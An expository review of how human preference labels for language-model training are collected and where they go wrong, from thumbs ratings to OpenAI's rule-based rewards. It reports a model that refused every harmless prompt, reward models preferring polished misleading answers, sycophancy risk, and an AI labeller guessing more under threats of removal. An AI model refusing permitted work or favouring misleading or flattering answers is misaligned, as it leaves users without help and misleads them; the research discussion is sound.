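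Participants readily used thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. In more serious scenarios, such as a potentially harmful answer, some instead looked for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. If real users do the same, the worst answers will receive fewer thumbs down than they should, and a reward model trained on thumbs will score them too high. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this is.

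Replacing thumbs with a five-star scale did not solve the problem. Participants found the scale unclear, and one complained of "too many shades of gray". Most liked choosing from a short list of reasons after clicking, with a box for comments. Such a list separates complaints about tone from complaints about accuracy, which a thumb alone can't do.

### Benefits and regrets that come later

Users who rate a response immediately can't account for consequences they haven't seen yet. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 workers to write two short business documents each with GPT-5.3. For the first document, about half used an interface that made them specify the reader, purpose and structure before the AI wrote a draft. Everyone used an ordinary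 chat interface for the second.

The extra questions raised the first document's score from an AI judge by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and human raters found a larger gain in a smaller sample. Yet participants who had answered the questions felt less in control and rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, so a developer who trained on these ratings would remove the questions.

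Some of the benefit appeared only after participants had rated the AI. Those who had used the questions wrote clearer prompts for the second document, which was also slightly better. Three days later, 65 percent of them remembered the topic of the first document, compared with 46 percent of the others, though only about half of the participants returned for this test.

The lower ratings may have been justified. Participants who had to answer the questions spent 28 minutes on the first document instead of 16, and they may not have found a small gain in quality worth the effort. They also gave their ratings before they had received the full benefit.

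Users can approve of harmful advice at first and regret it later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or let the AI make personal decisions for the user. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

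The pattern changed when users showed signs of having acted on the advice, for example by sending a former partner a message that Claude had written. These users often expressed regret, and their share of thumbs up was well below average. When users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, the share stayed above average, presumably because most of them still believed it. Later feedback therefore helps only if people discover that something has gone wrong.

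Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, so the higher approval rate doesn't prove that people prefer harmful advice. The thumbs also applied to whole conversations. In a separate test, the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and overall the model neither favoured nor avoided the problematic answers. That is better than the users' thumbs would suggest, but such a model would not correct the problem either.

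### Feedback without a click

Despite these biases, users know things about their own needs that other judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. They removed comments about personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Two AI models then revised the criticised answers, once with the user's comment and once without it.

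The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the comment and 70 percent without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. In cases where only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one.

The judge could also declare a tie, so 34 percent is not necessarily worse than guessing. The result is also less certain because an AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is firmer for answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged, because the AI's decisions on these matched human ones well. On these answers, the judge chose the corrected version 55 percent of the time for the larger model and 81 percent for the smaller one. A developer who replaced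 user feedback with AI judges would therefore lose useful information, although these comments contained far more detail than a thumbs down.

Comments like these are also more common than thumbs. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8 percent of turns, 13 times as many turns as had thumbs. Seven in eight of these signals were negative. The classifications matched human labels 75 percent of the time, but they still measured how the developer felt about an answer, so a correct but unwelcome answer could count as a failure.

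Some researchers also infer preferences from behaviour that users do not intend as feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they asked chatbots questions, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. Reward models that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55 percent of the time. A model that also used mouse and eye movements was correct 64 percent of the time. Mouse movements were especially informative for long answers, because people had to scroll to read them.

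When the researchers used predicted preferences to train eight language models with DPO, the average improvement in the quality score rose from 0.12 to 0.35. The 64 percent figure is probably too high, because they chose the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. The method also needs a further step to guard against sycophancy, because people may linger over an answer that is useful, confusing or flattering, and they move the mouse in much the same way for all three.

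## Acceptable and unacceptable answers in a Malaysian study

Thumbs feedback seldom shows whether several people would accept the same answer, but the binary labels in *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) do. For each of 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants marked the same three answers as acceptable or not. On 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. The researchers argue that picking a single winner therefore hides legitimate differences in cultural perspective. But participants accepted answers so readily that chance alone would produce almost the same figure, so the evidence for the cultural claim has to come from the reasons participants wrote.

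### What a single winner hides

The paper uses the question of when Malaysia became independent to illustrate the problem. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957. Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year can be right, depending on what the user means by Malaysia.

Suppose a third answer gives 1965, the year Singapore left, and nine labellers judge all three.

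| Answer | Labellers who accept it | Place in ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 8 of 9 | 1 |
| 1963 | 6 of 9 | 2 |
| 1965 | 0 of 9 | 3 |

If the developer keeps only the winner, 1963 and 1965 are treated as equally bad. The full ranking puts 1963 above 1965, but it would be the same if 1963 were also wrong. Separate binary labels show that two answers are acceptable and one isn't, so a method such as KTO could train on both acceptable dates as good examples.

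Chua and colleagues simplify when they describe standard training as keeping only the top-ranked answer. InstructGPT's reward model learned from every pair in a ranking, so it also learned to score the second-best answer above the third.

### How the researchers collected the marks

The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three models then wrote one answer each, with one meant to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to weigh both sides. The models did not always follow this plan, and on sensitive prompts their answers sometimes converged on cautious positions.

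Participants read that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept any number of the three answers. They gave a short written reason for each mark. The final group included nine Chinese, five Malay and two Indian participants, and four from indigenous groups in Sabah and Sarawak. Each prompt was randomly assigned to three participants.

### Testing the 79 percent figure

Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 64.9 percent. Suppose every mark were an independent draw with this probability p, regardless of the answer or the person. The chance q that at least two of three people accept an answer, and the chance that this happens for at least two of three answers, are

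$$q = p^2(3 - 2p) \approx 0.717 \qquad\qquad q^2(3 - 2q) \approx 0.805$$

The same assumption predicts the study's other main results. The percentages in the table are of prompts, except in the last row, where each case is one person judging the three answers to a prompt.

| Result | Reported | Expected from independent marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more answers with majority acceptance | 79.4 | 80.5 |
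| Exactly one | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| None | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Two or more answers with unanimous acceptance | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| A tie for the most accepted answer | 41.1 | 45.9 |
| One person accepts more than one answer | 70.1 | 71.7 |

With 107 prompts, chance could easily explain all of these differences. The 79 percent figure therefore mainly reflects the fact that participants accepted about two in three answers. If they had accepted 40 percent of answers, the same calculation would give 28 percent.

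The figure could reflect several cultural perspectives, tolerant judges, or three answers that were much alike. It does not prove that the marks were independent or that participants were careless.

Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. The same would be true if people marked answers independently of one another. An answer that one person accepts would then have majority support if at least one of the other two people accepted it, and the chance of that is 88 percent however many answers the first person accepts.

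They also report that answer A seemed dominant when they counted only winners, with 57 wins against 36 for B and 14 for C, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, and the paper describes the tie-breaking rule only as arbitrary. If ties went to the answer listed first, and the marks for each answer were independent of the others, A would have about 56 wins, B 31 and C 19. A's lead may therefore come mostly from how the researchers broke ties.

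### What the written reasons add

The researchers give four examples of answers that had majority support but lost to another answer. In one, participants accepted an answer that explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult, a judgment that depends on local culture. In another, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they liked an answer for balancing moral principle with career obligations, which people might praise anywhere. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and do not report how many of the participants' reasons refer to culture.

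In all four examples, all three participants accepted the winning answer, so nobody would have received an answer they rejected. The examples show that people found several answers acceptable, not that their perspectives conflicted. Stronger evidence of conflict would be a prompt on which people from Sabah accepted one answer and people from Kuala Lumpur another. The researchers couldn't test for this because they randomly assigned three people to each prompt. They also didn't train a model, so the study doesn't show that training on single winners would make a model forget the alternatives.

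### Sorting the causes of disagreement

In a larger study, *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether disagreement in preference data is error. They obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged.

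These rates don't settle the question either. If four labellers were each right 84 percent of the time, the accuracy implied by InstructGPT's agreement rate, they would all agree on only half of all comparisons, even if every comparison had a right answer. Strong preferences for opposite answers are harder to explain as mistakes, and they occurred in 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2.

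The researchers therefore read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. They developed ten categories from 100 pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check their agreement, which was moderate. The table gives the percentage of diverging pairs with each cause, and a pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
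|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16 | 0 |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than labelling mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses this result to argue that treating all disagreement as error would narrow the range of human values in the data.

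The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. Its most common causes are length and format, which few people would call values. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the labellers. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. A labeller who prefers the longer one may want the detail or may mistake length for quality, and the label is the same in both cases.

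Whether disagreement is systematic or random may matter more for training. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) applies this distinction to every source of disagreement, including the data, the task design and the labellers.

### Reward models on divisive pairs

Ordinary reward models are poor at identifying pairs of answers that divide labellers. Zhang and colleagues trained one on merged HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the average gap between its scores for two answers. The gap was 1.57 points when labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them judged the answers tied. When labellers strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed.

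The researchers then trained models to predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as an average. They gave each model one divisive pair and one on which labellers agreed, and tested how often it picked out the divisive one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On MultiPref, the new model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for an ordinary reward model trained on merged labels. The two were equally good at predicting which answer a labeller preferred. A developer who used the new model to set aside divisive pairs would still make many mistakes.

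AI judges have the same weakness, which affects how developers test their products. On MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 74 percent of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73 percent of the pairs on which they agreed. WildBench is a test based on real users' prompts. Among the 50 prompts that the researchers' model rated most divisive, the judge always preferred an answer that complied to one that refused. On six unclear prompts, a model asked the user what they meant, and it lost five times.

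### Whom developers ask

If people's preferences differ systematically, the choice of labellers affects which model looks best. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many conversations were about the participants' values or controversial subjects. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good.

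The models' ranking depended on who was asked. One Llama model fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal. The differences may also reflect the subjects participants chose to discuss, although the researchers balanced the types of conversation. But some people who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

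Kirk and colleagues then simulated small panels that each chose one model for everyone. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those that representative panels chose. Panels of 100 white people chose models that the population rated well on average but that left people who were not white worse off.

The most popular model in the American sample would be a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others. This figure alone doesn't show that people have different values, because under the Plackett-Luce model, an answer that everyone scores one point above three equal rivals would come first only 48 percent of the time. The differences between groups are better evidence that they do.

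### How merging ratings changes the trained model

Unlike the researchers behind PRISM and the Malaysian study, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the labels they collected, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. They used five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

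| Version of the ratings | Average reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Binary, neutral ratings dropped | 0.198 |
| Five-point scale, ratings averaged | 0.229 |
| Five-point scale, most common rating | 0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

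The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22 percent more than binary labels did. The researchers made the binary labels by converting the five-point ratings rather than collecting them from people, and they dropped the neutral ratings, which also left less training data. People who must choose between good and bad might judge differently, as they did when the format changed at UCLA.

Keeping every rating worked 53 percent better than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the majority vote was probably just a bad rule for this scale. Averaging also reduces each answer to one label, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Three people can easily choose three different points on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to using one person's rating. Majority voting and using one person's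 rating gave similar results. Using only unanimous ratings did worst, but they covered only about 15 percent of the answers.

The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. All these results measure how toxic or emotionally aware the answers were, so they don't show whether any model represented a wider range of views.

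### One answer or several

The practical reply to these studies is that a product must still give each user one answer. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) grant that merging judgements can be useful when a system has to choose. A developer can also consult many people and still set a single default. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should behave, compared their views with its written rules, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

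The reply is convincing when everyone accepts the winning answer, as in the four Malaysian examples, but weaker when a sizeable group rejects that answer. A product that gives one answer at a time can also be trained on more than one. A reward model could score both 1957 and 1963 highly, and the language model could choose between them according to the conversation.

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims for models that should reflect several views, and each needs different labels. The first is to cover the range of views that people support, for example by saying that Malaya became independent in 1957 and that Malaysia dates from 1963. Binary labels suit this aim because they show which answers belong in the range. The second is to follow a perspective that the user specifies, such as the history of Sabah. The developer then has to know who gave each label, or which perspective the labeler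 had in mind.

The third aim is to give each answer as often as people in some population would. If 70 percent of them say 1957, the model should give that answer 70 percent of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does this with survey data on people's values, and notes that few others have tried to train models this way. This aim makes sense for simulating a survey but is odd for a product, where the same question could get a different answer each time. Acceptance marks don't show what share of people would give each answer, because one person can accept both dates.

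Matching the overall shares can also hide serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swapped these percentages would misrepresent both groups but still match the overall 50-50 split.

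## Unclear instructions in OpenAI's safety labelling

Labellers sometimes disagree because the developer's instructions don't say what makes an answer better. They then use their own definitions, and the model learns a mixture of them. OpenAI has described such problems in its safety training. Some labellers favoured answers that gave a United States suicide hotline number, whatever country the user might be in. A gap in the instructions for collecting answers also led one model to refuse every harmless request in a test. OpenAI then wrote explicit rules and had an AI model check answers against them. Needless refusals became much rarer, although the experiments do not isolate the effect of clearer instructions.

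### What the models learned

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that underspecified labeller instructions may have led models trained on human feedback to give advice on committing crimes in some cases, and to refuse harmless requests or hedge too much in others. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused to answer because cigarettes are harmful. A later version warned about smoking, then suggested discount tobacco shops and duty-free shops. The report gives no example of a faulty instruction, so it does not show how much unclear instructions contributed to either problem.

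*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind the hotline example, in which OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Labellers who preferred an answer with a hotline number probably meant well, but the number would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers blame such choices on vague instructions, which leave labellers to rely on their own assumptions.

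A more serious mistake concerned which answers the labellers should collect. For each prompt, a labeller generated four answers and rated them from 1 to 7. OpenAI asked for diverse answers but did not specify how many of the harmless prompts should have a refusal among their answers, and only a third did. As a result, refusals appeared in the data as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The first model that OpenAI trained on these labels refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. The safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training data.

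Even if the labellers judged every answer correctly, a comparison between two helpful answers to a harmless question can't teach a reward model that refusing would have been worse.

To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained a second model. They had audited samples of labels every week and clarified the instructions, including the meaning of "diverse", but the fault became visible only after reinforcement learning had finished. Clearer instructions improve only future labels, so the developer has to correct, discard or replace the old ones. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* notes that a change in safety policy can also make existing feedback outdated.

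### Two readings of "better"

Suppose labellers see two answers to the cigarette question, a refusal and a list of shops, and the instructions are only to choose the better one. Each labeller applies their own reading of "better" correctly, but 60 percent take it to mean "safer" and choose the refusal, while the other 40 percent take it to mean "more useful" and choose the list.

With one labeller per pair, 60 percent of the labels favour the safer answer. If three labellers vote, the majority favours it about 65 percent of the time, and with fifteen, about 79 percent. Adding labellers therefore makes the more common reading of the instructions look more certain, whether or not the developer intended that reading.

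Majority labels also make the reward model favour the refusal more strongly. Over many such pairs, majority labels from fifteen people lead it to score the refusal 1.31 points above the list of shops, compared with 0.41 for single labels. Training on vote shares would keep the difference at 0.41, which reflects the disagreement more accurately but still favours the wrong answer if the developer wanted the useful one.

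With a small team, the whole dataset can follow a single reading. If the same three people label every pair and each keeps to one reading, there is a 65 percent chance that the dataset follows the safer reading and a 35 percent chance that it follows the other.

Agreement rates can't distinguish this problem from carelessness. Suppose labellers make no mistakes, but the two readings favour different answers in 56 percent of pairs. Two labellers then agree on 52 percent of these pairs and on all the other pairs, or 73 percent overall, the same as the agreement rate of InstructGPT's labellers. Asking labellers whether they understood the task would not help much, because someone with an unintended reading can find the instructions perfectly clear. In OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labellers, all 19 respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what to do.

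### Rules for an AI grader

To address this, OpenAI wrote the desired behaviour down as rules and had a language model check answers against them during training. For GPT-4, the checker sorted each answer into one of four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style, disallowed content, or a safe answer that did not refuse. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety measures.

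Mu and colleagues developed the method further by breaking the policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains an apology, refuses the request or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{labels}} + w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 + \dots + w_N\varphi_N$$

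where r_labels comes from an ordinary reward model and the weights w depend on whether the policy calls for a refusal. For example, say an ordinary reward model scores the cigarette refusal 0.6 and the list of shops 0.4. If "refuses the request" has a weight of −2 for harmless prompts, and the grader puts its probability at 0.95 for the refusal and 0.05 for the list, the totals become −1.3 and 0.3. The list now wins. The researchers fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, an answer the policy ranks higher leads by at least one point.

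The method still needs human labels, but far fewer. The researchers themselves marked 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. The grader also has to be a strong model. The largest one they tried judged the statements correctly 94 percent of the time, and the smallest only 44 percent.

The researchers compared three large models. They trained the first only to be helpful, the second also on the corrected human safety labels, and the third with the rules. The figures in the table are percentages. People judged the answers for the first two columns, and Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier, judged those for the third column.

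| Training | Answers without disallowed content, mostly harmless prompts | Harmless prompts answered | Answers without disallowed content, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

The model trained on human labels refused about 15 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 3 percent for the model trained with rules, but it was also the safest model. The researchers combine the first two columns into one score, on which the model trained with rules gets 97.1 and the one trained on human labels gets 91.7. The model trained without any safety data gets 95.8, because the score counts a needless refusal as heavily as disallowed content and about four in five prompts were harmless. The score is therefore a poor guide for a developer who considers disallowed content much worse than a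 needless refusal.

This comparison does not test vague instructions against clear ones either, because the labellers behind the human data had detailed scoring guidelines and months of practice with similar prompts. Training also applied the rules to the model's own answers throughout, so it could penalise a needless refusal as soon as one appeared, whereas the human labels covered only a fixed set of answers.

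A second experiment, with a smaller language model, better shows the effect of adding rules to existing labels. The researchers kept the reward model trained on human safety labels and added the rules to its scores. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered rose from 75 to 92 percent, while the share of answers without disallowed content fell from 99 to 96 percent. Explicit rules can therefore offset much of the excess caution in a set of labels without relabelling the data, though the model becomes somewhat less safe.

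### Priorities at OpenAI and intuition at Anthropic

OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers how to weigh competing qualities, but changed the order of priority partway through the project. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

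The researchers were considering how to teach models to refuse some requests, but they expected this to be difficult because acceptable risk depends on the application and a model that learns to refuse might also refuse harmless requests. The model in Mu and colleagues' first run later did refuse harmless requests.

When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, labellers were to prefer the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If they could not tell which of two flawed answers would do more harm, they were to mark a tie. Answers were also supposed to suit an international audience; for example, "football" should not mean American football. A rule like that might have prevented the hotline mistake. Even with these rules, the evaluation instructions ended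 with a request that labellers use their best judgement.

Anthropic gave its labellers more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They wanted to test training methods rather than define these words, and they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as much value for money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They also argue that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express in a choice but hard to write down as rules.

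Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 percent of some 320 comparisons, a rate they call poor. In OpenAI's summary project, labellers and researchers agreed 77 percent of the time. Freedom of interpretation is only one possible reason for the difference. Open-ended conversations are harder to judge than summaries, Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and not for agreement, and its researchers suspect the sample was unrepresentative.

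The researchers told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and gave them a page of worked examples with warnings about invented facts, statistics and web links. Yet workers often preferred answers with links that did not work. The intended standard was clear, but labellers may not make the effort to check links.

Anthropic separated the two main criteria. In one task, workers chose the more helpful answer. In another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so the two criteria often favoured opposite answers. Asking workers for the "better" answer in every conversation would have hidden these conflicts.

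The labels were still useful for training reward models, which scored 86 percent on Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another group found that people averaged 75 percent on the same test. The reward models made their most confident errors on honesty, scoring polished but misleading answers above admissions of ignorance.

### Thresholds for thumbs and priorities for rankings

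Instructions for thumbs-up labels need to state how good an answer must be to get a thumbs-up. Suppose a good answer should be accurate, complete and polite, and answers meet each of these standards 80 percent of the time, independently. If the instructions require all three, labellers will mark 51 percent of answers good. If they require at least two, labellers will mark 90 percent good. Labellers who are told only to mark "good" answers have to choose one of these rules or make up another.

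Labellers can rank answers without a threshold, but they need to know which quality takes priority when two conflict. OpenAssistant's guidelines, for example, put accuracy and helpfulness first. Omitting these priorities does no damage when one answer is better in every respect. When labellers instead judge answers one at a time, a missing threshold can affect every answer near the borderline, even one that is equally mediocre in every respect.

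Ratings need instructions that define each number and establish which kinds of response rank higher. Mu and colleagues give a simplified rule for requests that a model should refuse. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help gets 7, a refusal loses one point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and disallowed content gets 1. So a refusal that is both rambling and judgemental gets 5. The rule defines each number and places any ordinary refusal above an answer with disallowed content.

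### Prescribing a view or inviting opinions

A developer may not want all labellers to apply one standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, people apply the view in the guidelines, which suits a company that has to enforce a content policy. In descriptive labelling, they give their own opinions, which suits research into how opinions differ. The Malaysian study used descriptive labelling.

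In prescriptive labelling, disagreement between labellers shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. But disagreement may itself be the finding when the labelling is descriptive, and a majority vote would discard it.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

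| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but a short definition did not. People given the definition disagreed about much the same posts as people asked for their own opinions. Those with the definition probably used their personal judgement too, although they were asked whether a post met "the criteria for hate speech". A developer who gives labellers one sentence about helpfulness may therefore collect opinions while believing that the labels reflect a policy.

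This is the strongest evidence here that instructions matter, because they were assigned at random. However, it comes from binary labels on short posts, and agreement about a chatbot's long answers may improve less. High agreement also does not show that the guidelines are right.

### Worked examples and test items

Examples can make a rule concrete, but people may copy their incidental features. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly of questions that online workers had written to test language models. On average, 73 percent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 60 percent of the workers' questions repeated it. In one dataset about the duration of events, every example began with "how long", and so did 88 percent of the test questions.

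The tasks themselves might favour such wording, so the researchers also ran a small experiment with ten participants. When the instructions included examples, 68 percent of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38 percent without them. For another task, the share of questions asking for a name rose from 8 percent without examples to 32 percent with them.

These workers wrote questions rather than judging answers, so the result applies most directly to labellers who also write prompts, as InstructGPT's and Anthropic's did. Examples could plausibly affect judgements in a similar way. In one of Anthropic's worked examples, a user asks about the price of a flight, and in both of the good answers the assistant says it can't look it up. A labeller might learn not to reward invented prices, as intended, or might learn to reward disclaimers in general. Parmar and colleagues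 recommend using varied examples and showing each worker a different random selection. Adding more examples may not help by itself, because workers also amplified the pattern in several datasets with many examples.

The case for pilot rounds and regular audits is based mainly on practical experience. Röttger and colleagues recommend revising unclear guidelines over several rounds. OpenAI found gaps through weekly audits, but these did not reveal the shortage of refusals. This suggests that a pilot should include reading a sample of labels, training a small model and testing its behaviour.

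Test items are questions whose answers the researchers have already decided. Researchers can use them to check whether a labeller interprets the instructions as intended, which agreement between labellers can't establish. OpenAI used them to select InstructGPT's labellers. Anthropic found them hard to use because each worker held a different conversation. It tried having workers review one another's comparisons instead, but people who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, so the check could penalise the most ambitious work. The models also changed often, which changed the answers workers had to compare.

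Penalties for failing such checks can backfire, at least with AI labellers. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had to label people's occupations from texts that did not contain enough evidence, so the correct label was "cannot determine". The researchers measured how much more often it named an occupation for public figures, whom it might remember from training, than for invented people. Adding a sentence that threatened removal for low accuracy led the model to guess more often and raised this gap from 17.0 to 25.7 percentage points. A sentence that offered payment for definite answers raised it to 29.3.

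### Separate questions for separate criteria

If labellers disagree about how to weigh safety against usefulness, a developer can ask them to judge each separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested this on answers from the first round of its training. Workers agreed 61.7 percent of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.0 percent on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety when they judged the two separately. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90 percent of the separate judgements but fewer than 80 percent of the overall ones.

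Separate questions improved agreement only modestly, so much of the disagreement must have had other causes. Their greater benefit is that the developer can decide how to combine the answers and change that decision without collecting new labels. *Safe RLHF* trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. Workers also marked each response safe or unsafe, which gives the harm score a zero point that comparisons alone can't supply. Training then raises helpfulness while holding average harm below a limit, increasing the weight on harm whenever the average exceeds that limit.

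This arrangement would remove the two 60 to 40 readings of "better", though labellers could still read "safer" in two ways. More specific questions reduce that risk. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, propose yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as whether an answer is clear or whether its code includes comments. They prefer two options to a scale because people may agree that an answer is concise without agreeing on how concise it is. They also point out that KTO's good and bad labels don't record which quality the labeller had in mind.

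A language model extracted these judgements from the few sentences that NVIDIA's labellers had written about each answer for HelpSteer3, turning their comments into principles with a "yes" or "no". The model had to cite the words that supported each principle, because it had often invented principles otherwise. The researchers dropped the 14 percent of principles that an answer met only partially. They then kept only principles for which all the other labellers had mentioned something similar, which reduced the number from 1.2 million to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted judgement 89 percent of the time.

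Example answers also caused problems when the researchers put them in the language model's instructions. They heavily skewed the principles the model extracted, so the researchers removed the examples.

Reward models trained on these judgements could outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on similar data, and the best scored 86.2 percent on RM-Bench. This supports the format as training data, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent when they answer such questions themselves, because the labellers wrote freely and the researchers discarded most of what they mentioned. The principles also came from what labellers happened to raise, so a fault that nobody noticed would produce no label.

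*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) suggests a simpler addition, having labellers record the guideline behind each label. If OpenAI's labellers had done this with the hotline answers, a researcher could have seen whether the labellers were following a rule about offering help or filling a gap in the instructions.

### Whose judgement the rules contain

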